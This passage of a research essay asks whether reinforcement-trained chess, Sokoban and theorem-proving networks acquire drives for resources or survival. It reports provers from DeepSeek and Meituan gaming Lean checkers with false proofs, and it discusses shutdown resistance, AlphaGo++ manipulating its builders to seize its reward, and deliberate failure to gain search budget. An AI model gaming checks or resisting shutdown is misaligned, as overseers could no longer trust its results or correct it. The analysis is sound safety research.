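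The network may instead have learned patterns that span several moves, such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape". Recognizing this pattern requires information about h4, so disturbing that square would interfere even if the network never worked through the moves in order. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network does use similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which is some evidence against a large store of unrelated patterns. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike those in training or on slightly different rules. Unfamiliar positions would be the fairer test, because the network has no input that could indicate a new rule.

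Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "own pawn" or "square that an enemy rook defends". They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves in a position, and the two sets overlapped by only 7% on average. The network thus seems to assess the moves largely in parallel, whereas rival routes in the Sokoban network suppress each other as they form. The Leela network could be looking ahead along each line, but it could also be recognizing a different pattern for each move.

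Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Removing another white pawn, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 92%. Suppressing the internal feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. The researchers attributed the failure to the network giving too much weight to defence.

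### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that such failures follow a pattern. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues using the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if all the layers after a certain point contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but no longer does by the final layer. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

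Sandmann and colleagues applied the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues and obtained 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where the solution appeared inside the network but did not become its move. The forgotten puzzles make up more than a quarter of the combined set. To make lucky guesses less likely, Sandmann and colleagues kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles lead to checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

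In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Yet in 97% of cases, the network's own value estimates give it a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Removing the single attention entry that Jenner and colleagues had found still made the correct first move less likely. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last processing step.

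Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They measured how much each layer favoured moves that protect the player's own king, expose the opponent's, create threats or reduce the opponent's threats. Middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers favoured safe ones. The researchers then identified the change to the network's internal numbers that would strengthen its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and applied the opposite change in one late layer. They had used other puzzles to choose the layer and the size of the change. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles whose solutions it had previously found and then dropped.

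That figure probably overstates how often the push restored a solution that the network had already found. Most of the puzzles reward bold play, so a push towards boldness might help even where look-ahead had contributed nothing. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push gained 519 solutions and lost 129, and it solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. The case for an override is convincing because the steering result agrees with the probes, the attention experiment and the late point at which the correct move disappears. These causal experiments cover only one network, although forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

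Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on each forgotten puzzle, and it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the search itself did not generally prefer the quiet moves. Training on these positions would therefore have corrected the network, but it most likely never included them. The network appears to have learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games, and to apply it in positions where it is wrong.

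The preference for quiet moves is still useful. In a tournament among versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, while the version without the last layer had 1670. With enough search, the engine as a whole also finds the solution despite the network's preference. Without search, the trained habit can override the learned look-ahead. The network then plays a quiet move even though it holds the information that another move is better, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

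### From look-ahead to drives

The Sokoban studies bear on only one of the four conditions for deriving a drive. They show that training on reward can produce some of the necessary search, but they give no evidence of a goal beyond the present episode, a model that includes the system itself, or an action that affects its survival or resources. The route channels represent where boxes and the player will go, and even a longer route leads only to another square. Jenner described the Leela results as scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety" in a post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

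The closest thing to a drive in these networks is a habit of making extra moves that give them more time to compute. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the Sokoban network sometimes leaves a square and returns to it without touching a box, usually in the first few steps. A two-step detour lowers the reward by 0.2 but gives the network six more passes through its layers. Since finishing the puzzle adds 10, the detour increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points, even without counting the rewards for single boxes.

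Several results indicate that the network takes detours to improve its plan. Its plans were worse than usual when a detour began and improved faster than usual during the detour. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early detours disappeared. They also trained new versions that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. These versions stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent on detours and waiting stayed about the same.

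Time to compute is useful for almost any goal, so this is a small case of a trained policy giving up reward to get a general-purpose resource. But training reinforced the detours because they led to more finished puzzles, so the behaviour fails the novelty test. It stops without retraining once the network has had its extra time, which resembles success on the devaluation test, but a fixed rule such as "walk in a circle while the plan is weak" would stop at the same point. The habit is also specific to one game, whereas a drive has to appear across many situations.

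The forgotten puzzles suggest that behavioural tests could miss a derived drive. Suppose a chess network could calculate that postponing a shutdown would win it more games, but training had also given it a strong preference for routine moves. It might never postpone the shutdown in tests and still contain the calculation. Changing the network to weaken the preference, or adding a search program around it, could then bring the behaviour out, as both did with Leela's sacrifices. Finding the calculation inside the network would not show that it determines the network's choice, either. A researcher who assumed it did would have been wrong about Leela's move in all 8,648 forgotten positions.

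## What a chess or proof system could come to seek

Chess networks already seek to keep their pieces, give them room to move and protect the king, all of which help with almost any plan on the board. These goals resemble the resources, control and survival on Omohundro's list, but they exist only inside the game. Goals outside the game would include more computing time, a later shutdown or access to the file that stores the results.

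Theorem proving also has resources inside and outside the domain. A lemma, an intermediate result that later steps can use, is inside it. Computing time and control over the proof checker, the software that accepts or rejects a formal proof, are outside it. Reinforcement alone can teach a network to value the resources inside the domain. Whether the network could come to seek computing time or control over the checker depends on what it can represent and do.

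### How a means becomes valuable

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, carry it to a door and open it, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent learns a value for each situation with a discount of 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. When the agent is at the door with the key, its next action earns the reward, so the value is 1. One step earlier, when the agent has just picked up the key, the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At the start, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

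The agent learns these values backwards from the door. In the simplest method, it replaces the value of a situation with the reward just received plus 0.9 times the value of the next situation. After the first successful run, only the door has a value. The key gets its value on the second run and the start on the third. From then on, picking up the key raises the agent's estimate from 0.81 to 0.9, although the key has never brought any reward.

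Now someone leaves the door unlocked. A planner that knows this walks straight to the door, which makes the start worth 0.9 instead of 0.81. An agent acting from habit still fetches the key, because its stored value for going to the door without the key was learned when the door was locked. It will correct that value only if it happens to try the door without the key.

### Material, mobility and king safety

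AlphaZero trains its value estimates directly on the results of games instead of passing value back one step at a time, but the effect is similar. If players with an extra rook win 80% of their games and lose 20%, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An extra rook therefore raises the estimate, although the rules give no reward for rooks.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed this process over a million training steps. They took six scores that the chess program Stockfish calculates for a position, including material, mobility, king safety and threats. They then looked for the combination that best predicted the network's own estimate v:

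v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c contains the six scores, w their weights and b a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material began to matter after about 16,000 steps, and mobility, king safety and threats from about 32,000. In a separate analysis that used only piece counts, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps, close to the piece values that beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. The step-16,000 version misjudged exchanges and lost material. The step-64,000 version made long-term sacrifices that the step-32,000 version underestimated. By step 128,000, AlphaZero judged attacks better, so it sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended successfully and won.

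*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) shows how much a piece's value depends on the rules. It estimated piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games under ten sets of rules. In ordinary chess, a knight was worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. When pawns could also move sideways, they became more useful, so a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92.

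These figures suggest a chess version of the unlocked door. Suppose a network trained on ordinary chess has to play a variant in which pawns can move sideways. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses 1.05 pawns by the old values but gains 0.2 by the new ones. A network that relied on its stored values would not make the trade until further training corrected them. Adding a search that used the new rules would only partly solve the problem.

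As Gwern noted, programs of this type give up pieces when it helps them win, so they don't treat material as an end in itself. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, AlphaZero seems to value material less than conventional play does, and gives it up early for much later gains. It also plays to make its own pieces as mobile as possible and to restrict its opponent's.

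However, sacrifices alone are weak evidence that the network derives a piece's value from its consequences. Suppose the network estimates 0.2 for the position after keeping a knight and 0.5 for the position after giving it up to expose the opposing king. It will favour the sacrifice even if both estimates come from learned patterns, with the learned value of an exposed king outweighing that of a knight. McGrath and colleagues also warn that their method finds correlations, so the network might be responding to something that usually accompanies king safety instead of king safety itself.

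### Rewards that treat means as ends

A learned value for the key does no harm while the agent still prefers the opened door. But suppose the designers reward the key directly, with a bonus of b for every step the agent spends next to the key's hook with the key in hand. Staying there forever is worth b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b, while going on to the door is worth b + 0.9. If b is greater than 0.1, the agent does best by never opening the door.

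*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a slight mistake of this sort can have the worst possible result. In its three-state example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

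Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. A full round then appears to bring 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to bring 1 per step. The agent stays there and, under the correct reward function, loses 1 at every step, which is as badly as any policy in this example can do.

More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider a mistaken reward function r̂ that, apart from its scale and starting point, has the form

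r̂ = (1 − β) r + βV

where r is the correct reward, V is the value of a state as a route to later reward, and β is the degree of confusion between them. However small β is, the best policy under r̂ becomes the worst one under r if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The danger is greatest when the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards it.

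Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps on purpose, to speed up learning. A system that learns its reward function from people's choices can also come to reward such steps by mistake. A person who compares two short clips of an agent may prefer the one in which it picks up a key, because it will probably open the door next. Common methods attribute the choice to what happened in the clip, so they reward picking up the key for its own sake.

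Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Ibarz and colleagues had trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback. The function gave high reward near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on. Once the agent was there, its reward did not depend on the key, so being at the top of the ladder had replaced getting the key as the goal.

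The same mistake could make an agent resist shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and its reward function also rewards the steps towards shutdown. The agent could then stay on indefinitely and keep collecting reward for preparing to shut down. Marklund and colleagues call this treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but that description doesn't fit every agent. A planner that knew the reward function would work out that staying on is a means of getting more reward, whereas a simpler policy might only have learned to repeat the preparations.

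AlphaZero's reward avoids this mistake because it depends only on the result of the game. The network can learn that pieces are useful, but collecting them brings no reward if AlphaZero then loses.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in the formal language Lean. Lean is also a proof checker. It tracks the known facts and what remains to be proved, and each proof step changes this state. AlphaProof plays a game similar to chess, with proof states as positions and proof steps as moves.

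For a 2020 competition problem, AlphaProof proved that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. Its proof brings in a known inequality about weighted averages, then calls an automatic procedure that uses this inequality and a few hints to finish the proof. Like the key, the known inequality is useful only for what it makes possible next.

Hubert and colleagues report that the network has 3 billion parameters and first learned from 300 billion tokens, or small pieces of text. It then learned from 300,000 examples of proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning required many more problems, so a version of the language model Gemini translated about a million from ordinary mathematical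 language into Lean. This produced millions of formal problems.

For each problem, AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof. The network suggests steps, six at first, and estimates how promising the resulting states are. The search tries the steps in Lean and concentrates on those that look best. Some steps split a problem into several parts, and AlphaProof then has to prove all of them. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training reinforces the steps in it, so the network suggests better steps in later searches.

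For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives the problem. It generates millions of variants, tries to prove them and trains on the proofs it finds, until it can solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days.

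AlphaProof solves more problems when it has more computing time. On number theory problems from past Olympiads, it solved 38.6% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 61.3% with 12 hours. When it learned from variants of each problem, it solved 70.3% with 50 days of chip time per problem and 75.7% with 500. An explicit planner whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible, and whose model of the world included the computer it ran on, would therefore have good reason to seek more chips.

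### The conditions outside the domain

To derive a drive to avoid being switched off, a system needs a goal that extends past the current episode, a model that includes itself and its off switch, an action that affects the switch, and enough search to connect that action to the goal. To derive a drive for more computing time, it needs the same things, with the machine's workload in place of the switch.

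The *goal* condition fails most clearly for a shutdown between two chess games. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result of the current game, and later games have no effect on that prediction. The network could still have a wider goal, but the training does nothing to encourage one. During a game, however, a goal of winning that game would be enough to make staying on useful, if the system met the other conditions.

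An AlphaProof search can last much longer than a chess game, so an interruption could matter even to a system whose only goal was to solve the current problem. When AlphaProof trains on variants of a problem, the process as a whole works towards solving the original over many separate attempts. But engineers wrote the program that organizes those attempts, so the network doesn't need a goal that spans them, or even a way to tell a variant from the original.

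For the *model* condition, the inputs matter most. AlphaZero's network receives the current position and the seven before it, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible, how often positions have repeated and two move counters. It receives nothing about the processor, the operator or the time until a shutdown. AlphaProof's network receives up to 1,024 tokens of text about the proof. Its earlier training may have taught it facts about computers, but the state of a proof contains no information about which computer the network is running on or how much time remains.

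A network can still learn about an outside limit that affects its inputs and results. AlphaZero's training cut games off after 512 moves, counting both sides' moves, and one of the input counters shows the number of moves played. If a cut-off counts as a draw, the network could learn to delay until move 512 when it is losing. It would then respond to the limit as if it were another rule of chess, without representing the training program that imposes it.

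The *action* condition is even stricter for chess. The network can assign probabilities to 4,672 kinds of move, and the surrounding program accepts only legal ones. The system can't use any of these moves to request another processor or postpone a shutdown.

One of the network's outputs does affect how much computing a game uses. In 80% of AlphaZero's training games, the program resigned for a player once the network estimated an expected score of 5% or less. A more optimistic estimate would have kept the game going. But the program doesn't choose estimates for their effect on the length of the game, and training moves them towards the games' actual results. Training would therefore correct estimates inflated to get more computing time, rather than reward them.

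AlphaProof has a wider range of actions than a chess system because its proof steps are text. Some steps call automatic procedures that take much longer than others, so its choice of steps affects how much computing it uses. Lean, the language in which it writes proofs, is also a programming language, and what a step could do to the machine depends partly on which commands the developers allow. An ordinary proof step changes only the state of the proof, but a flaw in a proof checker can give a step unintended effects.

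AlphaProof can get more search by failing. In the main training, the program that assigns problems starts with 250 rounds of search and multiplies this number by 1.17 after each failure, up to 16,000. The number is about 1,200 after ten failures and reaches the limit after 27. When AlphaProof trains on variants, the number starts at 125 and doubles after each failure.

Getting a larger search budget after a failure is a weak incentive to fail. A prover that can already solve the problem gains nothing from a longer search for the same proof. Training also reinforces the steps of successful proofs, so it doesn't directly reward an earlier failure that led to a larger budget. The network could derive a reason to fail on purpose only if it represented how the budget works and had goals beyond the current attempt.

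The *search* condition shows how a system can plan well without deriving anything about the machine it runs on. AlphaZero's programmed search follows legal moves to legal positions, so no branch of its tree contains a shutdown or a new processor. Its network also seems to look ahead a little without the search. McGrath and colleagues could tell from the network's activations whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. More search of this kind would find more threats on the board, but it would find nothing about the machine's power supply.

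Unlike AlphaZero's search, AlphaProof's search runs each step in Lean and gets the new state back, so it doesn't have to predict what the step will do. If a step exploited a flaw in the checker, AlphaProof could find the exploit by trying the step, and training could reinforce it because Lean accepted the proof. This would be specification gaming, but it would not require the network to have a concept of a checker or a derived drive to control it.

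### Russell's cleverer Go program

A sufficiently capable system might work out that there is more to the world than its inputs describe. Russell (2019) develops this objection in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping advanced AI under human control, using the example of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that plays Go. AlphaGo's world contains only a board with 361 points. It contains no representation of the program's computer or the code that decides who has won, so AlphaGo cannot interfere with its reward.

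Russell then imagines a much more intelligent version called AlphaGo++. In training, it plays against near-copies of itself, so it wins only about half its games however good it becomes. It also notices that a Go board alone leaves a lot unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from and what carries out its own decisions. By experimenting, it works out how its computer and code operate, and concludes that someone must have built them. It places stones in patterns to communicate with its builders, and eventually persuades them to change its reward so that it always receives +1.

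The example shows that a restricted set of actions doesn't guarantee isolation. The 361 points on an empty Go board are more than enough to give each letter of the alphabet its own move. If people are watching and willing to respond, a program can influence them through an ordinary game.

But AlphaGo++ needs evidence as well as intelligence to learn about the computer it runs on. Many different computers could produce the same sequence of stones, so it could infer very little about its own from a record of games. Experiments would help only if AlphaGo++ could observe their results on the board. In self-play, the reply to an unusual pattern comes from another copy of the program, which plays to win, and there may be no person watching.

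AlphaGo++ would also have to remember its experiments. AlphaZero's network receives only the last eight positions, and its parameters stay fixed during a game. Further training could preserve what the network had learned, but training adjusts it to better predict game results and the search's choices. A theory about the computer would improve neither prediction unless the computer affected the games. The 512-move limit does affect them, but a network can learn to use it without any theory about computers.

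Russell's conclusion also assumes that AlphaGo++ aims to maximize its reward signal. Turner, who reviewed the book as TurnTrout, praised its explanation of how such a system could take control of its reward. He later added a note rejecting this view of reward for the reasons in his 2022 essay. An AlphaGo++ that wanted to win games of Go would have no use for a guaranteed reward of +1, though it might still seek control of the computer to play more games.

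Russell doubts that AlphaGo has a simple purpose. When every move loses against perfect play, it chooses more or less at random instead of setting a trap for a fallible opponent. When the best move is too hard to calculate, its mistakes might look like those of a program that wanted to give its opponent an exciting game. Russell concludes that "AlphaGo wants to win" is an oversimplification, and that imperfect training produced imperfect evaluation and search.

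The argument about AlphaGo++ is therefore plausible for a system that has memory, a way to experiment, people who respond to it, and a goal that outside resources would help it achieve. AlphaZero wouldn't necessarily acquire all of these by becoming better at chess. McGrath and colleagues probed it only for chess concepts, so their results can't rule out knowledge of the outside world, but neither its inputs nor its training gives much reason to expect such knowledge.

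A prover built on a general language model would start much closer to AlphaGo++, because it could have read about computers and people instead of having to infer from patterns of stones that they exist. Giving it information about its own time limit and a command that could change the limit would close most of the remaining gap, even if its mathematics did not improve.

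## Theorem provers that exploited their proof checker

Training can reinforce a false proof if a flawed checker accepts it. This seems to have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that DeepSeek trained to write proofs in Lean and released in spring 2025.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and training favoured proofs that earned more reward than others for the same problem. These models write a whole proof before Lean checks it, whereas AlphaProof tries its steps in Lean one at a time.

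The small model did surprisingly well on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The large model solved 49 of them, and the small one solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used certain facts about the sizes of finite sets that did not appear in the large model's proofs, and described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

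One of the two printed examples concerns a square grid with n rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that if some a rows and b columns contain only 1s where they cross, then ab is at most n. The model's proof rewrites ab ≤ n as a statement about sizes, but in place of a proof of that statement it has only a command for getting a suggested step from Lean. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows.

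### How the gap got past Lean

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks finished proofs. A much larger front end translates what the user writes into a form the kernel can check and reports any problems. Users can leave a gap in a proof to fill in later, and the front end normally warns them that the gap is there.

In the version that DeepSeek used, one kind of gap could suppress this warning when combined with a certain other kind of step. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on a forum for Lean users, explains that the front end then didn't record the theorem or pass it to the kernel. DeepSeek's software detected no error and counted the proof as correct. Rechecking with the kernel alone would not have helped, because the kernel never received the false theorem. Using Lean to list the theorem's assumptions would have exposed the problem, because Lean would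 have reported that no such theorem existed.

Rute listed at least three affected proofs. Two were the small model's solutions to Putnam problems, and the third was for a problem in MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. Correcting the MiniF2F result would lower DeepSeek's count of solved problems from 217 to 216.

The share of false proofs on PutnamBench was much larger in a later audit. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the small model with a newer version of Lean that still accepted such proofs. They ran it first with independent attempts at each problem and then with a tree search over proof plans. For every proof that passed, they used Lean to check whether it depended on an unfilled gap.

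| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Problems solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts under tree search to the search itself, but they think search could elicit more false proofs from a model that already writes them. They also credit Ren and colleagues with reporting the exploit, although that group's paper, as it appeared in April 2025, presented the pattern as a skill.

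### Why reinforcement is enough to explain it

Suppose that, on hard problems, the model finds a real proof in one of every 10,000 attempts and writes a false proof that passes the checker in one of every 1,000. A round of training with 256 × 32 = 8,192 attempts will then contain, on average, about eight false proofs that pass and fewer than one real proof. If a false proof is the only success in 32 attempts at a problem, the average reward is 1/32, or about 0.03. With that average as the baseline, the training update weights the false proof by 0.97 and each failure by −0.03, so the next round will contain more false proofs.

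The push is smaller on easy problems. If 24 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.75 and a false proof that passes gets a push of 0.25. Training therefore reinforces the exploit most where real proofs are rare, which fits its appearance on Putnam problems.

This would be specification gaming, which requires neither a desire for reward nor a plan to fool the checker. Nobody has traced how the pattern developed during DeepSeek's training, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits where the pattern appeared. Both models can write a proof directly or reason about it in words first. Ren and colleagues noticed the exploit in the small model when it wrote proofs directly. With 1,024 attempts per problem, that model solved 23 Putnam problems directly and only 11 when it reasoned first, while the large model solved 16 directly and 49 when it reasoned first. If the exploit had come from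 working out how to fool Lean, one would expect to see it in the stronger, large model, or at least when the small model reasoned first.

The exploit almost certainly fails the *novelty test*, because DeepSeek rewarded any proof that Lean verified and seems to have relied on the same faulty check throughout.

Nobody has run a proper *devaluation test*. An experimenter could tell the prover that Lean now rejects every proof with a gap, then count how often it still writes the pattern. But a small model trained only to write proofs may ignore the message, so the experimenter would first have to show that the model responds to other information about Lean. Vamshi and Yang's audit can't replace this test, because the exploit still worked in their version of Lean.

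The *causal test* would check whether the model internally predicts that Lean will accept a proof despite a gap. In another forum discussion, Rute pointed out that nobody there had seen the model's reasoning about the affected proofs, and that the reasoning might have looked as if the model "thought" the step was legitimate. When the model writes a proof directly, there is no written reasoning, so researchers would have to examine the network itself.

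*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), which began that discussion, also reports a small experiment. GasStationManager asked two general models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to check the false MiniF2F proof without using Lean. Both objected to the line with the gap. A language model can therefore recognize the problem by reading the proof, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek's prover did. The missing step was also a true statement, a standard inequality between two kinds of average, so the prover could have treated it as something Lean would fill in. In a second trial, both general models also rejected a valid proof, so they were not reliable judges.

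### Do provers exploit any flaw they can reach?

Others have generalized from the DeepSeek case. GasStationManager argued that a prover's reward is in effect the number of theorems the checker accepts, so training gives the prover an incentive to break the checker, and with enough exploration it will find any flaws. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of errors in tests of theorem provers, similarly concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises reward.

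A policy has to try an exploit before training can reinforce it directly, so a prover won't necessarily learn to exploit every flaw in its checker. Vamshi and Yang ran the same audit on two other provers that had learned from Lean's verdicts, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, and found no false proofs from either. These provers may never have come across the exploit, or their training may have used a check that rejected it.

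A case from a company's own training run gives the broader conclusion more support. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of its proofs that passed jumped, and the researchers found that the model was cheating. Their software checked that each file was valid Lean and still contained the original theorem, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model had learned to add commands and definitions that made false proofs pass. The fault was in the software around Lean, not in Lean's kernel.

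The researchers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then compared a version trained under the old check until step 100 with one trained under the new check until step 96. Each version wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems. The old check accepted 999 of the first version's proofs, but only 286 of those passed the new check, so about 71% involved cheating. The old check accepted 702 of the second version's proofs, and 499 of those passed the new check, so about 29% still involved cheating.

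The model went outside the mathematics it was supposed to do because doing so passed the check. Cheating also seems to have replaced some real proving, as one would expect if training reinforces whatever passes most often. The model improved under the new check as it trained further, so the improvement doesn't suggest foresight. A better test of foresight would be to tell the step-100 version about the new check and see whether it stopped cheating immediately.

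A prover can acquire an exploit in this way without meeting any of the four conditions for deriving a drive. A prover's narrow range of inputs is therefore a reason to doubt that it will plan against its checker, but it doesn't make the proofs more trustworthy.

GasStationManager suggested catching such exploits by planting false statements among the training problems. If the checker accepts a "proof" of one, the checker must be faulty. The post also warned that discarding every model caught this way may select for models that exploit the checker only on other problems. Rute doubted that planted statements would work well, because a language model may not try to prove an obviously false statement.

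Rute also questioned whether provers would always find new bugs. Rute thought such problems would become rare if developers relied only on a small, heavily inspected core, unless someone found an ingenious exploit such as a bug in the kernel.

### The flaws of 2026

People found two such bugs in July 2026. According to Lean's (2026) release notes for July 22, Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. It didn't affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

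In the second case, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and published it on July 25. According to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled one class of definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But using two checkers doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct because, according to the notes for the corrected version (Lean, 2026), Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit the kernel's bug and a separate bug in nanoda at the same time.

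In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a third flaw, this time outside the kernel. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a very short, meaningless proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

None of these discoveries is evidence of a drive. Trail of Bits had set a model to review code, Hulin used one as an assistant, and Kumar exploited the kernel bug deliberately. A model that finds a flaw because someone asked it to look is doing its task. It would be evidence of a derived drive if a prover looked for flaws unasked, in training or afterwards, because it had worked out that controlling the checker would help it get proofs accepted. The Lean release notes credit people with finding both kernel bugs and don't mention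 a prover in training. Meituan did report exploits that arose in training, but those relied on Meituan's own weak checks.

The discoveries do affect how often reinforcement could produce an exploit. If a prover tries a working exploit once in a million attempts, training with 8,192 attempts per round will include one about every 122 rounds. A general model that can find such flaws or has read about them might try one every 10,000 attempts, and most rounds would then include one. Greater knowledge can therefore make a reinforced exploit more likely even if the model never plans to deceive anyone.

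In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether a deceptive proof would appear within a year. To count, an AI-generated proof must pass Comparator and then be discussed by experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Both expect AI systems to cheat, but they disagree about how serious the result will be. The one betting that such a proof will appear thinks that reinforcement learning regularly produces cheating, that models are improving quickly and that no software is completely secure. This bettor is also unsure whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it has reported by looking for them, or whether some came up when a model cheated in training.

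The other bettor also expects more kernel bugs, but thinks experts will catch the proofs that exploit them. Lean lets users inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past one check often fails another. For example, Lean's front end rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz "disproof" when someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean code. The bet is about whether people will notice a false proof in time, regardless of whether it came from a habit reinforced by training or from a deliberate plan. A proof that subtly misstates the theorem would also count.

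## Whether trained policies use means that were never rewarded

The provers from DeepSeek and Meituan cheated in ways that their training had very probably rewarded. One could generalize from such cases that a trained policy never uses a means unless reward has already selected it. If this were true, derived drives would be impossible, and a policy would seek resources or resist shutdown only if training had rewarded it for doing so. Turner's 2022 essay doesn't make so strong a claim, since the robot in it predicts what pressing the button would do to its values and decides not to press it.

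### CoinRun and the surplus keys

Games make the claim easy to test, because researchers can move the reward and watch where the agent goes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used a policy gradient method to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill in new situations but uses it for a goal other than the intended one.

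The levels were new, but the behaviour was not. Running right had come before every reward in training, so reinforcement explains it.

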